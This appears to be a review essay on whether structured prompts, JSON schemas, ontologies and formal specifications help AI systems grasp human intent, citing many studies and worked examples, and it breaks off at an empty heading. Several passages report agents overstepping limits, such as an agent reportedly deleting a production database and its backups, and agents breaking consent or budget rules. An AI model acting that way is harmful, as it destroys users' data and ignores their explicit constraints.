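# Can Formal Schemas and Ontologies Make Human Intent Clearer to AI Systems?

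## What goes wrong when people tell an AI system what they want?

Most people who use an AI system tell it what they want in ordinary language. They type a request, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) answers with an essay, a plan or a piece of software. Many models now also work as agents, running programs, sending messages and changing files on someone's behalf. Ordinary language leaves out a great deal and can often be read in more than one way. Engineers and logicians have long dealt with this by writing in more structured ways, from forms with fixed fields to formulas that a machine can check. It is still unclear how much such structure helps when the reader is an AI system.

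*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" as an example of an ambiguous request. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one interpretation keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically write code that keeps one copy, which is probably what most people want. Someone who wants only the numbers that never repeat gets a program that runs without errors but returns a plausible, wrong list.

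One line of Python settles which of the two this person meant:

```
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list. The answer [1, 2, 3, 4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the original, and [1, 3, 4] passes. A computer can run this check on any list.

But the line also accepts an empty list, which contains no number that could break the rule. Lahiri's version has a second line that excludes the empty list by requiring every number that occurs once in the original to appear in the result. Even together, the two lines accept [4, 3, 1], where the order has changed, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate.

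### Intent, specification and three kinds of failure

A person's *intent* is what they want to happen, including what they would say if asked about a case they had not considered. For example, someone who asks for a list without duplicates may never have thought about its order, but would still object if it came back reversed. A *specification* is any explicit statement of what a system should do, in prose or in a formal language, so a casual request and a few lines of Python both count. The *specification gap* is the difference between intent and specification.

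A statement is *ambiguous* when it has two or more readings, as "remove duplicates" does. Verbs are a common source of ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a group of cases built on verbs such as "reconcile". No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of these cases. Sometimes the model happened to pick the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

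*Underspecification* means that a statement omits a requirement, so several incompatible behaviours satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who writes instructions for an AI travel adviser. The instructions cover the task and the tone and forbid bookings, but they don't cover visas. An itinerary with a visa reminder and one without it both satisfy the instructions, but a traveller who needs a visa and isn't reminded could be turned away at the border.

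Ambiguity and missing requirements are not always easy to tell apart. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a programming exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number. The paper classes the exercise as ambiguous, though one could also say that the exercise's author left out a requirement. The practical difference is that a careful reader can see an ambiguous word and ask what it means.

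*Non-compliance* is a different failure, in which the specification is clear but the system does not follow it. In a conversation from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, makes much the same distinction between "unfollowed constraints" and "unrequested actions".

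### How much damage an unclear request does

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of ambiguous and missing information. They wrote 48 computer tasks in seven versions each, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. In a file-counting task, the complete version asks for a line count, the one with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the one with no goal only identifies the file. Agents did the intended task within its constraints in 76.5% of runs with the complete version, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal.

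Those figures overstate the harm somewhat, because when an agent stopped to ask a question, nobody replied, and the unfinished run counted against it. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the two rates to 31.6% and 36.6%, still less than half the rate for complete instructions. The result for missing constraints is more worrying in practice, because the user would have seen a completed job. Agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule they hadn't been given.

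Vague references to objects are especially harmful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same software-operations tasks, varying only the wording of the instructions. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. At the vaguest level, where phrases like "the old one" fitted several objects, they did so in 8.6%. The agents ran on models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, well short of the strongest now available, and nobody approved their actions, so the size of the drop is more informative than either number. The paper also cites a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups.

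Consistent answers are weak evidence that a model has understood a request. Richter and Papadakis found that asking a model the same thing several times and comparing the answers often fails to reveal an unclear request, because models settle on one wrong reading and repeat it. This happened on over 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a standard set of simple programming problems, and the rate could exceed 50% when the descriptions were made deliberately unclear.

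Still, people get by with incomplete requests most of the time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. Models fill many of the gaps correctly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They were good at guessing formatting conventions but poor at guessing requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a weather warning.

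### What a more precise language could cure

Ambiguity is the natural problem for formal schemas to address, because a formula in a language with fixed rules has only one meaning. A person who writes the formula has therefore chosen one reading, though it may not be the one they wanted.

Formal notation helps only indirectly with underspecification. An empty field labelled "constraints" may remind writers to think about constraints, but no notation can supply a requirement they never thought of. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that descriptions that spelled out the constraints roughly halved the mean number of failures in generated programs. Even a light structure was enough to eliminate errors about how to break ties. Constraint omissions, however, fell only from 76% to 51%.

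Writing down all the requirements can also make a model less likely to follow them. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, while GPT-4o, given 19 requirements at once, followed them 85.0% of the time. An author who fills gaps by adding requirements may therefore find that the model misses some of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may well handle longer lists, but they still break instructions. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on office-style tasks, some with extra instructions about how to do the work. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at those tasks, the model reached the requested outcome but broke an instruction on the way. The task writers had selected for cases that a strong model gets wrong, so these results show how agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

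Clearer wording cannot stop an AI system from breaking a rule that was already clear, but a machine-readable rule can let another program enforce it. In *Concordat* (2026), a customer-service agent had to get the customer's agreement before changing anything. When customers pressured it, an ordinary agent broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs with a Haiku model and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1. A second agent never broke it, because the software around it mostly withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had agreed, and not because the rule was explained better.

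Software engineers distinguish *validation*, checking that a specification says what people want, from *verification*, checking that a system does what its specification says. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* traces a popular summary of the difference to the engineer Barry Boehm in 1984: validation checks whether one is building the right product, and verification checks whether one is building the product right. For the list of numbers, running the Python check against the model's code is verification. Deciding whether the person wanted to lose both 2s is validation, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can decide that.

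Easterbrook (2010), in *The Difference Between Verification and Validation*, calls validation "extremely subjective" and verification relatively objective, provided the documents are precise enough. NASA's handbook for systems engineers discusses products that pass verification but then fail validation and have to be redesigned or even cancelled. Easterbrook says that failure to validate is the root cause of most software-related accidents, though he gives no figures.

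### Five degrees of structure

Between a casual request and a logical formula there are several stopping places. Suppose a shop wants to clean up its customer list before a mailing. In free prose the owner might write:

```
Please remove the duplicates from our customer list.
We only want to write to each person once.
```

The second sentence already does useful work, because it gives a reason from which a sensible reader can infer a good deal. A *structured prompt* is still natural language, but it divides the instruction into fixed fields such as goal, audience and constraints:

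```
Goal: one entry per customer, for a mailing
Constraints: keep the newest entry; change nothing else
```

A *typed schema* is a machine-checkable description of which fields a message has and which values each may take. A program can reject a message that leaves out a required field or puts an unknown value in it:

```
match_on: one of "email", "name_and_address"
keep: one of "newest", "oldest"
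```

The schema makes the owner choose how to match entries, but the word "email" carries no account of what a duplicate is. Two people may share an address, and one person may have three. An *ontology* addresses meaning more directly. It is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations, with axioms (rules that restrict how the terms may be used). Put into English, two axioms for the shop might be:

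```
Every Entry describes exactly one Customer.
Two Entries are duplicates if and only if they describe the same Customer.
```

A *formal requirement* is a condition on the system's behaviour, written in a logic or programming language so that a machine can check it:

```
for all x, y in result: if customer(x) = customer(y) then x = y
for all x in input: some y in result has customer(y) = customer(x)
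```

The formula requires that every customer be kept and that none appear twice. This is much stricter than the opening request, but it still leaves out the preference for the newest entry. It also assumes that customer(x) gives the right person for each entry, though whether "A. Novak" and "Anna Novak" at one address are the same woman is a fact about the world that the formula can't establish.

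### An old hope and an old dispute

The wish to replace loose words with exact signs is much older than computers. From the 1670s the philosopher Leibniz worked on a "universal characteristic", a system of written signs that would stand for ideas much as algebraic signs stand for quantities. As Couturat explains in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), simple ideas would get simple signs, complex ideas would get combinations of them, and rules for manipulating the signs would replace verbal argument. Leibniz thought natural languages were full of "innumerable equivocations". With the new signs, two philosophers who disagreed would pick up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" But Couturat notes that every such deduction is relative to its premises, and the premises include the definitions of the words. In the engineers' terms, Leibniz's calculation could verify that a conclusion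 followed from the premises, but someone would still have to validate the premises themselves.

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) defended formal notation against proposals to program computers in people's native languages. He argued that changing the interface can add work for both the person and the machine, rather than just shifting part of a fixed amount to the machine. He saw formal notation as a privilege because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are nearly impossible to avoid in prose. He thought people call their own language natural because it lets them easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

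He was wrong to expect natural-language programming to fail, since coding agents now write whole applications from a few sentences. His worry about unnoticed mistakes has held up better, as the program that keeps one copy of each number shows. He also assumed that the machine would follow its instructions exactly, which a language model does not always do.

One response to this history is that formal structure removes wrong readings, so people should put more of what they want into forms a machine can check. Lahiri takes this position in calling for "intent formalization", in which AI systems help to write the checks. Another response is that someone must still translate the intent into the formal language, and can make the error there instead. Livshits (2026) argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that formal proof has merely "shifted the burden of absolute precision onto the mathematical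 specification", which for a messy real application is often harder to write than the program.

Both claims can be true of the same formula, and they differ more on how serious translation errors are than on whether they happen. The open question is whether the mistakes people make in translation are fewer, or at least easier to find, than the misreadings they replace. For example, the two-line rule about duplicates accepts [1, 1, 3, 4]. A programmer who tries a few lists will notice that in minutes, but the shop owner, who does not read Python, may never notice.

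## Do structured prompts work better than plain prose that says the same thing?

The mildest kind of formal structure is the structured prompt, which often follows a template of fields with an acronym for a name. Prompting guides recommend this kind of structure, and experiments in which the template does better are easy to find. But many of these experiments compare the template with one short sentence that leaves out much of the template's information, so the better answer could come from either the fields or the extra information.

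In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared short prompts with "checklist-improved" ones on summarising, explaining, planning and coding. The short planning prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe." The improved one asked for a day-by-day itinerary for two adults for seven days on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving. Over 24 trials of each kind with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the short prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8 and the improved ones 7.50. The improved planning prompt added requirements that the short one lacked, such as the budget and vegetarian food, although Ghosh says that the content of each task stayed the same. The improved prompts were also ordinary paragraphs without headings or labelled fields, so the result is evidence that more detail helps, but it doesn't show whether structure does. Even the evidence for detail is weak, because the same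 person ran and scored all the trials for a given model, and the scoring wasn't blind.

### How to separate content from form

A fair test needs at least three prompts for the same task. The first is short. The second adds information in plain prose, and the third puts exactly that information into a structured form. The difference between the first two is the value of the content, and the difference between the last two is the value of the form. (*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) uses the same kind of prose control to study the format of a model's answers, which is a separate matter.)

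The content of a prompt can affect accuracy much more than its notation. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) tested how well ten models could judge whether ten published reviews complied with PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what a systematic review (a methodical survey of the research on one question) should report. Without the checklist, the models were right 45.2% of the time. With it, they were right between 78.7% and 79.7% of the time, whether it was written in plain text, Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists), or JSON or XML (notations programs use to exchange labelled data). Supplying the checklist therefore raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, while the choice of notation changed it by at most one. However, a checklist is a list of separate items even in plain text, so the study did not compare structured prompts with continuous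 prose.

### The ISO 25010 experiment

In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira (2026) ran all three prompts on programming tasks. A non-functional requirement (NFR) concerns how a program does its job, such as how quickly or readably, rather than what it computes. Programmers often state these requirements in a few words. Pereira took the extra content from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality that breaks them down into defined characteristics.

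The experiment covered four requirements: performance, error handling, readability and the avoidance of "code smells", which are patterns that suggest poor design. For code smells, the one-line version was "Avoid code smells in the implementation." To make the two longer versions, Pereira first filled in a single record with the purpose of the requirement, the matching parts of the standard, a few constraints, and criteria for accepting the result. One version turned the record into a paragraph and the other printed it as JSON. Much shortened, the pair looked like this:

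```
Prose: Keep functions cohesive and limit nesting.
JSON:  {"attribute": "code_smell",
        "constraints": ["keep functions cohesive", "limit nesting"]}
```

Every version had ten wordings. GPT-5.4 used each wording to write solutions to the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, producing 19,680 programs in total. Pereira ran the programs against the original HumanEval tests and a harder, extended set, and counted the style warnings from an automatic code checker.

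| Requirement | Extended tests passed (one line / prose / JSON) | Style warnings per ten lines (one line / prose / JSON) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 82.8% / 82.4% / 81.8% | 0.88 / 0.69 / 0.79 |
| Error handling | 81.0% / 76.0% / 78.4% | 0.57 / 0.42 / 0.43 |
| Code smells | 84.6% / 84.2% / 84.0% | 0.67 / 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Readability | 84.9% / 84.8% / 84.4% | 0.60 / 0.55 / 0.56 |

Prose and JSON came out nearly level on correctness. On the original tests they never differed by more than 1.3 points. The largest gap on the extended tests was 2.4 points in favour of JSON, for error handling, and it was not statistically significant once Pereira had corrected for the number of comparisons. The study also reports an effect size, Cliff's delta, which for two sets of results *x* and *y* is

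δ = P(*x* > *y*) − P(*x* < *y*)

Delta is 0 when neither set tends to be higher, and 1 or −1 when one is always higher. In the comparisons of correctness between JSON and prose, it stayed between −0.023 and 0.023.

Richer content did reduce the number of style warnings in the programs. The reductions were significant for all four requirements, in both the prose and the JSON versions. But most of the improvement seems to come from mentioning quality at all. GPT-5.4's programs had 1.85 warnings per ten lines when the prompt had no quality requirement, and between 0.57 and 0.88 when it had a single line on quality.

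Error handling is the odd case, because the fuller description lowered the share of programs that passed the extended tests from 81.0% to 76.0% when written in prose and to 78.4% in JSON. The programs contained more error-handling statements, as the prompt had asked. But HumanEval's tests expect exact outputs, so a function fails if it raises an error where the test expects an ordinary value. Pereira leaves open whether these programs were better designed or merely less compatible with the benchmark. Either way, asking for error handling seems to have made the programs less likely to meet an unstated requirement, which was to return the values the tests expect.

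The null result on correctness is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.4 passed at least 92% of the original tests under every condition, which leaves little room for a prompt to help. Every prompt also described the function in the same plain text, and JSON carried only the quality requirement, which the tests barely measure. On style, the paragraph scored slightly better than the JSON for all four requirements, but Pereira did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. The exercises were single short functions, and Pereira suggests that structure could matter more where a requirement has to fit several parts of a large system together.

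The study also credits richer content with making style warnings vary less from one wording to the next. But the ten rich wordings shared most of their text and the ten one-line wordings did not, so some of that consistency came from the shared text. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports a similar result for coding prompts. JSON and YAML, another notation for labelled data, scored significantly higher than the baseline on a measure of stability based on overlapping text, and the paper suggests that unchanging section headers may be one reason. Fixed headers would raise such a score even if the model understood users no better.

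### Three templates and a ceiling

Much stronger claims for templates come from the developer of one of them. In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, Peng (2026) tested 5W3H, which has eight fields: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Two popular rivals were CO-STAR (context, objective, style, tone, audience, response format) and RISEN (role, instructions, steps, end goal, narrowing constraints). The 60 tasks were requests such as a travel guide to Tokyo or a market analysis, each in Chinese, English and Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each request in six versions, giving 3,240 answers, and a fourth model, DeepSeek-V3, scored them from 1 to 5 for "goal alignment", or fit with what the user probably wanted. These are the averages over the three models:

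| Version of the request | Chinese | English | Japanese | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.34 | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.46 |
| 5W3H as raw JSON | 4.67 | 3.11 | 4.64 | 4.14 |
| 5W3H written by hand | 4.84 | 4.25 | 4.96 | 4.68 |
| 5W3H filled in by AI | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.83 | 4.93 |
| CO-STAR | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.98 |
| RISEN | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.98 |

Peng concludes that dividing a request into explicit dimensions is a main cause of the improvement, whichever dimensions one picks. The data don't support this, because none of the six versions is a plain paragraph with the same information. The scores are in fact evidence against it. In English, the hand-written 5W3H prompt scored 4.25 and the AI-written one scored 4.97, though both have the same eight fields, so the choice of fields doesn't explain the difference. A single English sentence also scored higher than the hand-written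 English template.

The near-tie among the last three rows doesn't show much either. When nearly every answer gets a 5, three templates of quite different quality would look the same, as Peng acknowledges.

The low score for raw JSON seems to contradict Pereira. The conflict is clearer in an earlier experiment, in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* by Peng (2026), because there the JSON and the hand-written prose had the same content. In English, the JSON scored 2.45 and the prose, which had a heading for each field, scored 4.23. The gap was smaller in Japanese (3.39 and 4.44) and in Chinese (4.09 and 4.61). One possible explanation is that Peng put the whole request into JSON, while Pereira put only an added requirement into it. The models also differed, since the earlier experiment used DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and a Kimi model, probably all weaker than GPT-5.4. There may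 also have been a problem with the English prompts, because in the later experiment raw JSON beat the single sentence in Chinese and Japanese but lost badly in English. Peng had blamed the poor English results on English-language models being sensitive to format, but the same models answered in all three languages. Until someone repeats the comparison with other prompts, it is safer to conclude that a request written as a bare JSON object can work badly than that it usually does.

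### Whose intent is in the template?

A deeper problem with the scores near 5 is that nobody wrote down what a user wanted before composing the prompts, so the judge couldn't check the answers against anyone's recorded intent. Peng also describes the judging in two ways. In one passage, the judge is given only the original task description and the answer, in which case a high score means that the answer would suit a typical person who made the request. In another, the judge checks answers to structured prompts against the fuller specifications in those prompts, which would mean that it held them to a different standard from the other answers.

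The AI-written prompts raise the issue most directly. A user types one sentence, and another model (Qwen-Max in the later experiment) makes up the purpose, audience, length, tone and the rest. The result looks like a detailed statement of intent, but the details come from a model's idea of what people usually want. If that model knows nothing about the user except the sentence, then a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality applies:

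*I*(intent; expanded prompt) ≤ *I*(intent; sentence)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, so the expanded prompt reveals no more about this user's intent than the sentence did. Peng cites the same inequality for the next step, from the prompt to the answer. The expansion may still lead to a better answer, because a sensible guess about the usual reader of a travel guide is better than none. But the expansion can't distinguish a family with a toddler from a couple on their honeymoon when both typed the same words.

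The user adds new information only by reading the expansion and correcting it. Fifty people did this in Peng's user study, each with a task of their own. Their average satisfaction was 3.16 out of 5 with a single sentence, 3.66 with the AI's unedited expansion, and 4.04 after they had edited it. They also reported needing 1.62 rounds of conversation with the template and 4.05 without it. But each person used the same task for all three versions and tried them in that order, so by the last attempt they had seen two answers and had more practice at saying what they wanted. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation and says practice almost certainly explains part of the gain.

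Another figure from the same study may be more informative. Of the 50 participants, 34 adjusted at least one field the AI had filled in, and nine adjusted three or more. The paper presents this as evidence of accuracy, since most people changed at most two of the eight fields. It also means that the model got something wrong, or not quite right, for about two-thirds of users, and those errors remain if a user sends the expansion without reading it.

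Peng founded the company that runs the expansion tool, and designed, ran and analysed the experiments without independent help. The paper discloses this, and the prompts and scores are public. In the earlier experiment, DeepSeek-V3 expanded the prompts, wrote a third of the answers and judged all of them. The later experiment used separate models for these jobs. This removes one source of bias, but there is still no record of intent.

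### Pseudo-code, flowcharts and Markdown

Form seems more likely to matter when instructions describe a procedure, since prose is a clumsy way to describe a process with many branches. In *FlowBench*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave agents the rules for 51 kinds of job, such as helping a customer search for an apartment. The rules came as ordinary text, as a flowchart in a simple text notation, or as pseudo-code, which looks like a program but is written for a reader rather than for a computer to run. GPT-4 translated the text into the other two forms, and people checked that the content matched.

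The flowchart helped when GPT-4o had to choose the next step in a conversation that had gone correctly so far, perhaps because a flowchart makes it easier for a model to find its place in a procedure. GPT-4o's score for using the right tools, which counts both wrong calls and missed ones, was 75.5 with the flowchart, 69.1 with text and 69.0 with pseudo-code. But the advantage disappeared over complete conversations with a simulated customer. GPT-4o achieved all the customer's goals in 42.7% of those conversations with the flowchart, 41.7% with text, 43.2% with pseudo-code and 35.1% with no rules.

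GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model, succeeded in 37.0% of conversations with text but only 31.3% with pseudo-code, barely more than its 29.8% without rules. The exact figures no longer matter much, because these models are now at least two generations out of date and Xiao and colleagues used another model from the same family to judge success.

Controlled natural language is a less formal alternative to pseudo-code that restricts ordinary language to a fixed vocabulary and grammar so that each sentence has only one reading. *FlowBench* provides little evidence about its benefits, because annotators had already checked the original text for correctness and completeness before GPT-4 translated it, which probably left few ambiguities for any notation to remove. The main benefit of a controlled language should come earlier, when the writer has to choose one meaning for each sentence.

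Even trivial formatting once seemed to matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sclar and others on how "spurious features" of a prompt's design, such as its formatting, affect the output. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that formatting mattered much less when it tested five models with between 10 and 160 instructions at once, in Markdown or plain text. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of instructions followed never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points between the two formats, and neither was consistently ahead. Gemini Flash did 5.1 points better with Markdown at 80 instructions but 1.7 points worse at 120, so testing it only at 80 would have wrongly suggested a general rule in favor of Markdown. The clearest pattern came from a Qwen model, which followed instructions better in plain text at five of the six prompt lengths, by 4.8 points at the longest.

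There is much more advice on prompting than such evidence. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 papers and company blogs, sorted their recommendations into 21 properties of a prompt, and counted the papers that supported each one. It found at most four papers supporting clear logical structure in any of six groups of tasks.

### Which content is worth writing down

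If content accounts for most of the gain, it matters which facts people include. In experiments on underspecified prompts, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). They wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and left out the rest, then measured how often the answers met each one. The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o3-mini, the newest of which dates from early 2025.

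Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Models reliably guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements overall, but the rate varied widely by type. They guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, 32.0% of those about style and only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as a reminder about visas.

Developers don't seem to know which of their instructions are necessary. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from real prompts, models met 65.2% without being told, and only 14.3% were conditional. The popular templates may also encourage unnecessary instructions. CO-STAR has a field for the format of the response, which models tend to get right anyway. None of the three templates has a field for exceptions, although a careful writer could put them under RISEN's constraints or the "how to do it" of 5W3H. A field for exceptions might be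 more useful than another one for tone.

Exceptions are also hard to find by trial and error. Suppose that a requirement is relevant to a share *r* of requests, that the model violates it in a share *v* of those, and that the developer notices a violation with probability *n*. To discover the requirement with probability *p*, the developer has to read about

*N* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *rvn*)

answers. For a requirement that applies to one request in five and fails half the time, a developer who notices every failure must read 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With a new model or a revised prompt the count starts again.

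Long lists of requirements hurt performance, more for Llama 3.3 than for GPT-4o. With 19 requirements in the prompt, Llama met 79.7% of them on average. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the success rate of the other by more than 5%. This happened, for example, when a prompt asked for an explanation that beginners could follow and also for a description of the code's error handling. Yang and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter, and the outputs met 3.8% more of the full set of requirements.

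Something similar may have happened with the longest template. In Japanese, GPT-4o scored 4.60 with the AI-written 5W3H prompts and 4.95 with a one-sentence prompt. Scores were lower only on business and technical tasks, where the judge found that responses lacked elements the prompt had asked for. On reasoning tasks, Do and colleagues also found that improving a single property of a prompt often worked better than improving several at once.

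### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

The benefit of form probably shrinks as models improve. Pseudo-code was a handicap for GPT-3.5-Turbo but not for GPT-4o, and in 2026 the choice of format made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4. These results come from different tasks, so they don't establish a trend. Still, no recent experiment with matched content suggests that a strong model needs a request split into fields to understand it. The main evidence against this is the collapse in performance with raw JSON in English, which involved models from 2025 or earlier.

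The answer is less simple for content. Peng reports a "weak-model compensation effect", in which the AI-written template raised Gemini's score by 1.01 points and Claude's by 0.22. "Weak" here means only that a model scored low with the one-sentence prompt. GPT-4o was the oldest of the three models and gained the least, 0.18 points. Gemini's low starting point came from Chinese and Japanese; in English it gained 0.52 points, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.53. Scores are capped at 5, so the models that started lowest also had the most room to improve. These results therefore don't establish a general rule about model strength.

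Research on unstated requirements gives somewhat better evidence that stronger models need fewer instructions. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But when Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who relies on a model to guess requirements correctly may find that the next version misses some of them.

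A future model may reliably guess that travellers want to hear about visas, but it can't determine that these two have $2,500 and don't want to drive unless they say so or it can look up the facts.

The one remaining way form could matter a great deal is by helping people work out and say what they want. One participant in Peng's user study had to design a survey about the response to a flood and didn't know where to start. The fields led them to settle the survey's purpose, population, timing and length. An experiment that takes a finished record and prints it in two notations can't detect this benefit, because the thinking is done before the comparison starts.

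Questions, like fields, can draw people out. Ghosh tested prompts that told the model to ask up to three questions first. These averaged 6.67 out of 8, better than the short prompts and worse than the detailed ones, though with Claude they scored slightly higher than the detailed prompts (7.38 against 7.25). Neither Peng nor Ghosh ran the experiment needed to find out whether a template helps its writer. Researchers would have to record what people want in advance, then have some fill in a template while others spend the same time writing free prose or answering questions, and compare the results with the record.

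## What does a typed schema guarantee, and what can still be wrong?

A typed schema is stricter than a structured prompt because software can reject a message that doesn't fit the schema. Developers mostly apply schemas to what the model writes, while the person still makes requests in ordinary language. The model turns the request into a *tool call*, a short structured message that makes another program, for example, search a database or send money.

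Suppose that Anna Novak returns a $30 lamp to the shop, and the owner tells an AI agent to refund her to the card she paid with. She has two cards on file, ending in 4417 and 4471, and she used the first. The refund tool might have the following schema, in a standard notation called JSON Schema:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "account": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["card_4417", "card_4471", "credit"]},
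   "cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
   "note": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["account", "cents"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The field "account" has an *enumeration* ("enum"), so its value must be one of the three listed strings. The amount must be a whole number of at least 1, and the note can be any text. A call is invalid if it leaves out the account or the amount, or if it adds a fourth field. The owner wants the call {"account": "card_4417", "cents": 3000}.

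Types carry little meaning by themselves. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a thermostat tool whose "temperature" field takes any integer. One version of the tool's schema includes only names and types, without descriptions. It accepts the value 20 but doesn't specify whether that means 20°C, a comfortable room temperature, or 20°F, which is below freezing.

### How software enforces a schema

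One way to enforce a schema is to check each call the model writes and have the model try again if the call is invalid. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* describes these retry loops as slow and expensive, with no guarantee of success. *Constrained decoding* prevents the model from producing an invalid call.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid calls. At each step it works out which tokens the grammar allows next, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For an allowed token *t*,

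*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the agent has written {"account": " and must now fill in the value. The probabilities here are invented, and each candidate counts as a single token for simplicity:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's card | 0.50 | 0 |
| card_4471 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| card_4417 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
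| credit | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The three allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.50, so the mask doubles the probability of each. The wrong card is still more likely than the right one, by five to three. If the software picks the most probable token, the $30 goes to the wrong card, 4471. That call has the right fields and types, and the account exists, so it passes every check. Without the mask, the most probable value was "Anna's card", which the payment system would have rejected, and someone would probably have looked into it. In this case the mask has replaced an error that people would notice with one they might not.

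Still, masking does help on average under certain conditions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of the doubling in the table. If the right answer has *T* tokens, and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₜ are the allowed totals at each step on the way to it, then

*P*′(right answer) = *P*(right answer) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

No *Z* can exceed 1, so the probability of the right answer can only stay the same or rise. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and that the schema permits the right answer. The last assumption fails if Novak paid with a card that the shop has since removed from her file. The correct value then has a probability of zero, and the agent has to name a wrong account if it makes the call at all. A fourth value such as "ask_owner" would let the agent make the call without naming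 a wrong account, but whoever writes the schema has to anticipate this case.

The mask can also change which valid answer is most likely when values take several tokens. Suppose the model gives "card_" a probability of 0.40 and "credit" 0.10, and the grammar rules out everything else. After "card_", the model gives 0.90 to numbers that aren't on file and 0.05 to each of the two that are, one of which is 4417. Without the mask, it would write "credit" with probability 0.10 and "card_4417" with probability 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Masking at each step rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so "credit" gets 0.20 and each card on file gets 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. Both answers have become more likely, as the proof requires, but "card_4417" is now more likely than "credit". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of masking myopic because it checks only whether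 the next token breaks the grammar. Other methods avoid the distortion, but an exact version would take too much computation.

The guarantee also has practical limits. When *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) sent real users' schemas to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the providers rejected some, most often because a schema was too large or complex to compile (132 cases) or used an unsupported form of the rule about extra fields (89 cases). Speed is less of a problem than it once was. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcing JSON slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

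### Well-formed, valid and intended

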